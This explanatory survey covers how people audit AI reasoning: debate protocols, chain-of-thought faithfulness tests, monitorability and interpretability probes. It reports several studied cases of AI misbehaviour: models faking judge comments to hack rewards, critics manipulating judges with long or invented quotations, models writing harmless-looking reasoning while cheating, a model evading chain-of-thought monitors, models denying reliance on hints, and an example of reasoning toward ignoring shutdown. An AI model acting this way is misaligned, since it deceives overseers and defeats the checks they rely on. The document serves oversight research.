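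Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified game with one round, Alice picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low. She wins 0.1 if the claim is true, the difference between 90% and 100%, and loses 0.9 if it is false. She will pick a true claim nine times in ten, so her average winnings are 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Hiding the flaw from both sides no longer helps her. In the full protocol, the debaters repeat this at several levels, and human judgement settles the last one.

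Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can limit her average winnings when she is dishonest. The computing power required rises exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each level, so each level can have only a few. An honest Alice can also win, provided she knows the answers to her own smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

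For example, if 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, 14 of those 60 could be wrong and most studies would still favour the drug. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 100%.

When Alice can offer only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, giving up completeness to protect soundness. Prover–estimator debate is therefore best suited to conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence, while a kernel can easily check a chain of 1,000 essential steps. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that introduced an error into the theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed.

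### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train the stronger model to make its reasoning easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, and a larger model, the prover, to write them. They rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier when it played a "sneaky" one. The wrong solutions then became training examples for the next verifier.

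The researchers found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to follow, while training it to write solutions that are easy to check makes it somewhat less accurate. The method also relied on known answers, though the researchers hoped later versions would need few or none.

### Do debates help judges?

Early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022, short debates failed to make judges more accurate, but a year later another group found that debate helped. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the second group attributed the difference to holding longer debates, letting judges ask questions, and not letting them read the story. The earlier judges had a short time to look at it.

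Later experiments with AI debaters suggest that the benefit of debate depends heavily on whether the text is hidden from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid the text and found that debate helped, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements. Some of that benefit probably came from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found weaker or no gains. These tasks are closer to auditing AI reasoning, where the auditor often has the whole argument and needs help understanding it.

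*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case with newer models. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only from the model that proposed the solution. The table gives the change in a score out of 100 that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally.

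| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

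The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. Accepting a wrong solution is the error an auditor most needs to avoid. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The useful part of debate here looks more like a good review than the long exchanges in the theory, though the researchers didn't test whether rebuttals help during training.

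### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The experiments covered scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

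The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so accuracy would have risen by about nine points even if participants had only become confused and started guessing. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. People who heard one AI system argue for one answer went from 51% to 49%, but they started about ten points higher than the debate group, so the two changes are hard to compare.

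When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence also helped identify correct judgements. Of the judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but these made up only about 28% of the total.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to defend the false statement, whereas Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with a correct solution. This difference may partly explain why the AI judges in the two studies performed differently.

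Weak judges may do better if the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements step by step before a judge decided. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but lowered stronger judges' performance by about 3%. Those results come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation offers little protection if both models make the same mistake, because they have no disagreement to resolve.

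### Training debaters against a judge

A judge that works well on ordinary arguments may fail once a model has trained to persuade it, as the faulty verifiers in the previous section did. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge's votes provided the reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation.

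Without a critic, the model learned to cheat by including fake comments from the judge or a critic in its solutions. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on the correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer than without the critic. That matters in fields with no answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

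The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by removing its chain of thought and shortening its replies, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the replies used capital letters and accusations.

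Kenton and colleagues also tried training the critic to convince the judge of the truth, using the correct answers. The critic learned slowly, even though a separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In this experiment at least, finding a flaw was easier than persuading a weaker judge that it was real. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so it was supposed to accept a solution that reached the correct answer through bad reasoning.

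### Debaters who are more persuasive than people

Human judges face a further problem if AI systems are more persuasive than anyone the judges have dealt with before. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world-championship debaters and other human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

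The study tested whether people changed their minds, not whether they ended up with true beliefs. It also didn't have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In a debate, both sides can be equally persuasive, and the judge does well if true claims are easier to defend. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that more persuasive debaters can then help the judge, at least when they can quote from a text the judge hasn't seen. Obfuscated arguments are a reason to doubt that true claims are always easier to defend.

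Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage to how quickly they supply large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human reply speed and message length. This fits Kenton and colleagues' experience with long critiques, and suggests that a judge should limit how much each side can write to avoid being overwhelmed. But such a limit can also prevent an honest debater from explaining a difficult point.

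The finding is more worrying for someone who consults a single AI system, as most people do, because nobody argues the other side and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may go unchallenged.

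## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A judge can correctly decide who won a debate without learning how either AI system reached its answer. The chain of thought is the obvious place to look for that process. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Reading alone can't establish faithfulness, because an invented explanation can be as fluent and sensible as an accurate one. Researchers therefore change something, usually the question or the chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes too.

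### Planting a cue

In a cue test, the auditor adds a hint to the question, like the colleague's suggestion in the clubbing case, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, a complete account of the process would mention the hint, so the auditor looks for it in the written reasoning.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. Their prompts included worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

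In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models in a similar way. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, describes pairs of prompts that were identical except for a hint in one. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model reached a cosine of 0.8, noted that 4/5 is 0.8, and concluded that the answer was 4.

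Other experiments have produced very different rates. One found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially trained for reasoning. A 2026 study of 12 open models found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate depends on the model, the cue and what the researchers count as a mention. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) cites an experiment in which models denied relying on hints that had changed their answers.

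### What an omitted cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that written reasoning can leave out a cue and still be accurate in what it includes, because a network combines many influences and a short text can mention only some of them. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, in which at least 80% of the texts omitted a cue that had changed the answer. They then tested whether those texts had any effect on the answer.

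One cue was the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option other than the model's original choice. The test separates two routes by which this sentence could influence the answer:

1. The model writes one text for the plain question and another for the question with the cue. The second text doesn't mention the professor.
2. The researchers pair the plain question with the second text. If the professor's option becomes more likely than it was with the first text, the influence came through the text, because the professor is no longer in the question.
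3. They pair the question that includes the cue with the first text. If the professor's option becomes more likely here, the cue influenced the answer directly.

Both routes affected the answers, in proportions that varied by model and task. The effect through the text was clearly above zero for all three models on all three question sets.

That is good evidence about cause and effect, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know about the professor. In the clubbing case, a colleague's suggestion could lead the model to write the false claim about fibrosis, which could then lead it to choose carcinoma. The text would have contributed to the answer, but a reader would not know that the colleague had shaped it. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction. They call a text causal if changing it would change the answer, but a faithful text must also disclose whatever else influenced the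 answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question up to 128 times. With the professor cue, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the cue at least once in 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that the single texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the cue was in the question's formatting. A 90% chance over 16 attempts is still compatible with most single texts omitting the cue. If every run had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 runs would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. The count also depends on an AI judge that was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a mention, and found only 31% of the real mentions.

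### Deleting a step

Another test is to remove part of the reasoning and check whether the answer stays the same. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked 16 models to think step by step. They then deleted one sentence from each reply and asked the model for the answer again, giving it the question and the remaining sentences. They repeated this for every sentence. In a second test, they gave the model the question and only one sentence of its reasoning.

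On 486 medical exam questions, removing a sentence from Claude Opus 4.6-R's written reasoning changed its answer 1.7% of the time. A single sentence was enough to recover the answer 88.9% of the time. In one question, a 61-year-old man has mottled skin on his feet and an acute kidney injury two weeks after a cardiac catheterisation, and 6% of his white blood cells are eosinophils. The model diagnosed cholesterol embolisation, in which cholesterol from an artery wall breaks loose and blocks small vessels. Basu and Chakraborty use one of its 11 steps, which cites the eosinophils, to illustrate the kind of step that could almost always be removed without changing the answer. They call such reasoning "decorative".

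The experiment doesn't establish that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. Deleting the model's sentence about eosinophils still leaves the finding in the question, which stays in the prompt, so the model can read it there or solve the whole problem again. The single-sentence test has the same weakness, because Claude may have answered from the question without using the sentence.

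Basu and Chakraborty recognise that a model might have several routes to the same answer, but their calculation does not rule this out. They argue that if a model has k independent routes, each sufficient alone, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on film reviews after only 0.1% of deletions, so they conclude that it would need an absurd number of routes, at least 1,000. But their inequality makes 1,000 the maximum. Two routes are enough to explain the result, because when deleting a step breaks one route, the other can still lead to the same answer, so the answer never changes. When a review contains the words "very, very slow", the review itself is one of the routes.

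The follow-up experiment also fits redundancy better than pretence, because Claude's answers depended much more on individual sentences when the evidence was finely balanced. Deletions changed its answer 3% of the time on invented reviews with one clear cue, and 35% of the time on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story.

The study's high scores are harder to trust than its low ones. OpenAI's o4-mini is its main example of genuine reasoning, because 88% of deletions changed the model's verdict on film reviews. But when o4-mini received the review and one sentence of reasoning, it recovered its verdict only 1.6% of the time, while guessing between the two possible verdicts would succeed about half the time. Most likely, many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changed verdicts. A similar fault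 had earlier inflated Claude's score on classifying news articles to 73%, and the score fell to 3.5% once the researchers corrected the program. Faults like this raise scores, so they can't explain Claude's 1.7% on the medical questions.

### Telling redundancy from pretence

Deleting one step can't show whether the model had a backup or never used the step, but other designs can narrow this down.

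The simplest test of whether a model needs its written reasoning is to remove all of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate on film reviews without reasoning as with it, so it probably didn't need the text. On school maths problems, its accuracy was 55 points higher with reasoning, so the text as a whole mattered there, even though deleting any one sentence changed the answer less than 4% of the time.

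A more informative design removes each step twice, once with the other steps intact and once with them damaged. The True Thinking Score, which Jiachen Zhao, Weiyan Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines these two measurements:

| Remove the step, others intact | Remove the step, others damaged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The answer needed the step |
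| No change | Answer changes | Other steps served as a backup |
| No change | No change | The model ignored the step, or could answer from the question |

The published score averages the two effects, so an auditor who wants to detect backups should look at them separately. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) makes the related point that cue tests and other tests of the whole text can show that the text influences the answer, but not how this influence is spread over the steps.

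An auditor can deal with the last row of the table by changing the fact in the question as well as the sentence that cites it. In the embolisation case, the auditor would delete the eosinophil count from both the question and the reasoning. If the diagnosis changes, the finding mattered and the model was right to cite it, even if the answer never depended on the sentence citing it.

Researchers with access to the network can also train it to forget what a step states, then ask the question again without any reasoning. If the answer changes, the step described something the answer depended on. Zaman and Srivastava applied this test to texts that had omitted a cue. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could evaluate contained a step that passed. This standard is lenient because one passing step is enough for the whole text to count as faithful. Fewer texts from Gemma-3-4B than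 from Llama passed this test, but more passed the test that replaces the text with dots, so the two methods can rank models differently.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. This works because a model takes its earlier text as input, and nothing in that input marks what someone has edited. Amii reports that both changes caused large drops in accuracy on difficult benchmarks, and that a mistake did the most damage near the beginning. On easy benchmarks, even removing the whole chain made little difference.

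The results on difficult benchmarks don't support Amii's broad conclusion that people shouldn't use chains of thought to ensure safety or even rely on them for debugging. If an early mistake in a chain of thought makes the answer wrong, the model was using the chain's content.

Corrupting a step has one advantage over deleting it, which is that the model gets a false statement to follow instead of a gap it may fill correctly. But an answer can survive a corrupted step because the model detected the mistake. Models also correct their own mistakes without writing down the correction. Barez and colleagues describe a solution that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without explanation. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

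Saffarini's *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tries to avoid this problem by requiring two answers. The study inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then had each model give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch. Across 1,320 trials, the models scored 56.1% for faithfulness. The newest scored 67% to 69%, and the smallest 35% to 42%.

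These scores partly measure how well a model carries out an instruction to follow a text, which may be why the stronger models did better. They show that a model can compute an answer from altered reasoning, but not that it normally gets its answers that way.

Saffarini also reports that the models recognised an error in the corrupted text only 4.1% of the time with a hint that there might be one, and 1.5% without. That is surprisingly low, since one of the eleven models was GPT-5, which caught most wrong steps in the Hard2Verify benchmark. When the test used text with a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, because the models only had to match strings. The results depend so much on format that neither figure is a good measure of how well the models detect errors in general.

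The most drastic change is to replace the reasoning with dots. Zaman and Srivastava did this to reasoning that had omitted a cue, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% of cases in one. Other researchers have shown that strings of dots can improve a model's performance on certain tasks, probably because each extra token lets the network do more computation before it answers. Barez and colleagues note that this worked particularly well after training with dense supervision. Models can therefore do useful computation without readable text, but the content of ordinary reasoning may still matter.

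### Telling the model that someone will read its reasoning

If chains of thought leave things out, developers might try to make models write more honest ones. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) tested a prompt that told the model someone would monitor its reasoning and instructed it to state any strategic considerations. The reasoning got longer and contained more of the phrases that the researchers' software flags as signs of manipulation. The abstract reports that penalising unfaithful reasoning didn't make answers depend on the reasoning, but the experiments used only this prompt, not a penalty during training.

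To test whether answers depended on the written reasoning, researchers replaced the network's internal values at the reasoning's position with values from a run that had no reasoning. They compared the effect with the effect of replacing values elsewhere in the prompt. A score of 0 means the answer didn't depend specifically on the reasoning. Both factual questions scored 0, while two of the three logic questions scored 0.37 and 0.56.

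The main probe used eight questions and a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. It tracked the probability of a fixed reference answer, but on every question the model had less than a one in 100,000 chance of writing that exact answer. The researchers call the pattern they found causal bypass and describe it as dominant, but the experiment is far too small to show that it is. It also doesn't show whether a real training penalty would work.

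### Does reasoning text mean anything?

Researchers interpret this evidence very differently. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought are "mumblings". He thinks a reasoning model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval. In his view, the text makes a suitable answer easier to retrieve, much as muttering can jog a person's memory. In his group's experiments, replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't reduce a model's performance on a formal task. A model trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

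Those results show that a model can succeed with text that makes no sense as reasoning, but not that the text is meaningless whenever a model succeeds. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the text, the model's accuracy fell even though it had about as much text to work with, which is evidence against the general claim.

Melanie Mitchell takes a more moderate position. She accepts that writing out reasoning makes models more accurate, but says the text isn't necessarily faithful and much of it isn't useful. Shi and colleagues support the last point with tests of open reasoning models, in which between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to maths questions. Mitchell's own research found that models can do well on visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts, so she doesn't treat a high score as proof of general reasoning.

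Sébastien Bubeck says OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". As evidence, he cites the chain of thought behind the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. He says OpenAI has released it, but the company had released only a rewritten summary. He dismisses an Apple study, in which reasoning models failed completely on sufficiently complex puzzles, as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models. Newer models may well have overcome that failure. But solving a hard problem shows that the whole system works, not that the written reasoning describes everything the network did.

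Barez and colleagues think researchers trust a model's written reasoning too readily. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They argue that a single line of reasoning can't capture how a network works out an answer in several ways at once. For example, a model might find the square root of 144 both by recalling that 12 × 12 is 144 and by running a procedure, but write down only one of these.

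Their case against treating the text as a full explanation is convincing, but their definition of faithfulness is a problem. It requires the reasoning to be logically sound as well as accurate about how the model reached its answer. A model that openly reported choosing a diagnosis for a bad reason would therefore count as unfaithful, even though an auditor would learn a great deal from the report.

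One view is that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine, which a doctor can check. Checking the justification would audit the argument, but it would not reveal that the model relied on similar cases, so the doctor couldn't anticipate how the model would handle a patient unlike any of them.

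### Monitorability

For some purposes, an auditor doesn't need a faithful account of the model's reasoning, only a monitorable one. Monitorability is the degree to which someone reading the chain of thought can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour. Suppose a coding agent can't get a program to pass its tests and writes that it will edit the tests because they are out of date. The stated reason may be false, but a reader can still see what the agent is about to do and stop it. A faithful chain of thought would also be hard to monitor if it ran to 400 pages.

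Researchers can measure monitorability by collecting texts from runs with and without some behaviour, such as following a planted cue, and counting how many a reader (a person or another model) classifies correctly. The score applies to that behaviour and that reader.

Reasoning is easier to monitor when the task requires it. In a standard language model, each token passes through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for later tokens. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers, for example, will usually leave partial products in the text. Following a colleague's suggestion requires no intermediate steps, so the suggestion can influence the answer without leaving a trace. Monitoring is therefore particularly difficult in cue tests. Lanham and colleagues' results fit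 this explanation, since cutting the reasoning mattered most on difficult problems.

The written reasoning can stop revealing what the model is doing, though. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers used a chain-of-thought monitor as part of the training reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says that monitorability has decreased since the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can sometimes evade monitors that read its chain of thought, mostly in tests that instruct it to. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease", and The Stack says the documentation reports lower scores at most output lengths. OpenAI also says that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so it may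 behave better overall but be harder to check.

OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. We would expect this if difficult tasks force a model to write out its working. But well-hidden reasoning would be hard to find, so finding none is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

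Changes in design could weaken the link between difficulty and written working. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so the network can do more computation before it has to write anything. The safety experts in Fortune's report worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

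### What outsiders can read

The leading companies keep their models' raw chains of thought private, so outsiders can't run most of these tests on them. A company may give more access to an evaluator it has hired, but other researchers have to work with summaries and visible replies. Basu and Chakraborty, for example, deleted sentences from the reasoning in o4-mini's visible reply. The model could reason privately before writing that reply and again before giving its next answer.

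It isn't always clear which text a company has released. Two human experts used Codex, another OpenAI model, to help produce the summary that Bubeck called the chain of thought. A summary can help mathematicians follow the argument, but they can't tell from it how much of the original text was necessary or what the experts and Codex left out.

Auditors often have only stored transcripts and can't run the model again. Santano's reasoning-consistency scanning is designed for this case. A language model reads each transcript and judges whether the answer follows from the reasoning, regardless of whether either is correct. In one test transcript, a warehouse robot's controller concludes in its reasoning that it should ignore a shutdown signal, but its answer accepts the shutdown. Santano had altered the answer to create the mismatch. The scanning also covers reasoning that contradicts itself,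 is incoherent, doesn't address the question, is too thin to support the answer, or raises considerations that the answer ignores.

On 60 labelled transcripts, the best scanner, Claude Opus 4.6, found 71% of the inconsistent cases, and 96% of the cases it flagged were inconsistent. It didn't correctly label any of the five self-contradictory texts. Santano then applied it to safety tests of three other models and found inconsistency rates from 0% to 26%. The lower rates are hard to interpret because the benchmark contained only 15 clearly consistent transcripts. The scanner flagged none of them, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%.

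A consistent transcript can still be unfaithful. If a cue leads the model to an answer and the model then writes a consistent argument for it, the scanner will find nothing wrong. Inconsistency is more informative, because reasoning that doesn't support the answer can't fully explain how the model reached it.

Even that inference requires the original text of the reasoning. The 26% rate came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which provides only a summary of its reasoning. In one flagged case, the model had to say where a piece of code most likely came from. The summary ended by favouring a test of AI models, but the model's answer was training data. The model may have contradicted its reasoning, or the summary may have omitted a final change in that reasoning. The transcript doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

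## Can the model's internal computation be audited directly?

A transcript often can't show where an answer came from, but whoever runs the model can record every number the network computes. Researchers can also change those numbers and see what happens to the answer, though working out what the numbers mean is harder.

As a language model reads a text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token it is. Each later layer updates the vector, and after the last layer a fixed calculation turns it into scores for every possible next token. The model's weights are the same for every question, so anything it computes about a particular patient has to be in the activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept, so researchers look for directions,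 which are weighted combinations of the numbers that go up when a concept is present.

### Probes and "Reasoning Theater"

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know when a model settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They record the activations from many runs, label each run with the letter the model finally chose, and train the probe to predict that letter. On a new question, the probe gives a probability for each letter at every point in the reasoning.

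Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. They compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer from unfinished reasoning. In the first, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. In the second, they showed the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the first model had settled on an answer. If the probe can predict the answer and Gemini can't, the activations already contain information about the answer that the text hasn't yet revealed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

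On MMLU-Redux, whose general-knowledge questions mostly require recall, the probe was accurate from the start, long before the reader was. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers also measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two benchmarks was about half as large.

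One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

A model whose reasoning is called "performative" may be checking a good first guess rather than pretending to reason. In another example, about the output of some Python code, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer for Python 2. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to the Python 3 answer. An auditor who had dismissed the rest of the reasoning as performative once the probe reached 90% would have missed the step that corrected the answer.

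According to the paper's abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The published counts for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux show a weaker pattern. Such moments made up 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed at or above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. Neither the text nor the probe's prediction consistently changed first.

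Other groups have also found that models commit to answers early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) reports that models often move from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026), a probe of the model's activations could sometimes predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

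A high internal probability for the correct option also doesn't show that the model can solve the problem. In a physics example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the internal measure gave at least 89% to the correct option, B, through all 15 steps of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning, but the written calculation arrived at 0.5 m/s instead of the correct 1.58 m/s. The model may have reached the right answer by a method it didn't write down, or it may just have favoured the letter B. The paper acknowledges that its measure may detect commitment to an answer even when the model can't solve the problem.

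### Swapping one thought for another

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. The researcher replaces part of an activation, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the answer changes.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. To do this it presumably had to identify the animal, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The test went like this:

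1. In the middle layers, the researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the direction for "spider" and in the direction for "ant".
2. They swapped those two values and left the rest of each activation unchanged.
3. They let the later layers run as usual. The model now answered 6.

To find the directions, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens calculates

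softmax(W × norm(Jh))

where W is the model's own table for turning final vectors into token scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top of the resulting list contains words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging matters because it separates what the model could say from what it happens to be saying in one context.

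The researchers repeated the swap on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the unspoken middle step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to the predicted one in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "ant" direction might already contain some "6", so that swapping it in would just insert the answer. Swapping the middle step worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

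The same study shows why reading activations isn't enough. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens listed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model named the language as French but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. An auditor who assumed from the list that "Spanish" was driving the continuation would have been wrong.

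In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed nearly all the two-step questions when the researchers removed the directions across enough layers. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working. This supports the argument that written steps can help a model solve hard problems.

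The lens can list only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how the model relates them. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model attributed eight legs to the spider. Some lists make no sense, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these directions, as the Spanish continuation did.

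### Attribution graphs

Patching usually requires a guess about which concept to change. An attribution graph maps the intermediate steps behind one answer, so it can suggest what to test. To build one, researchers train a second network to break activations down into features, which are learned directions that each respond to something fairly specific, such as numbers ending in 5. They label each feature by looking at text that activates it. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep the strongest links.

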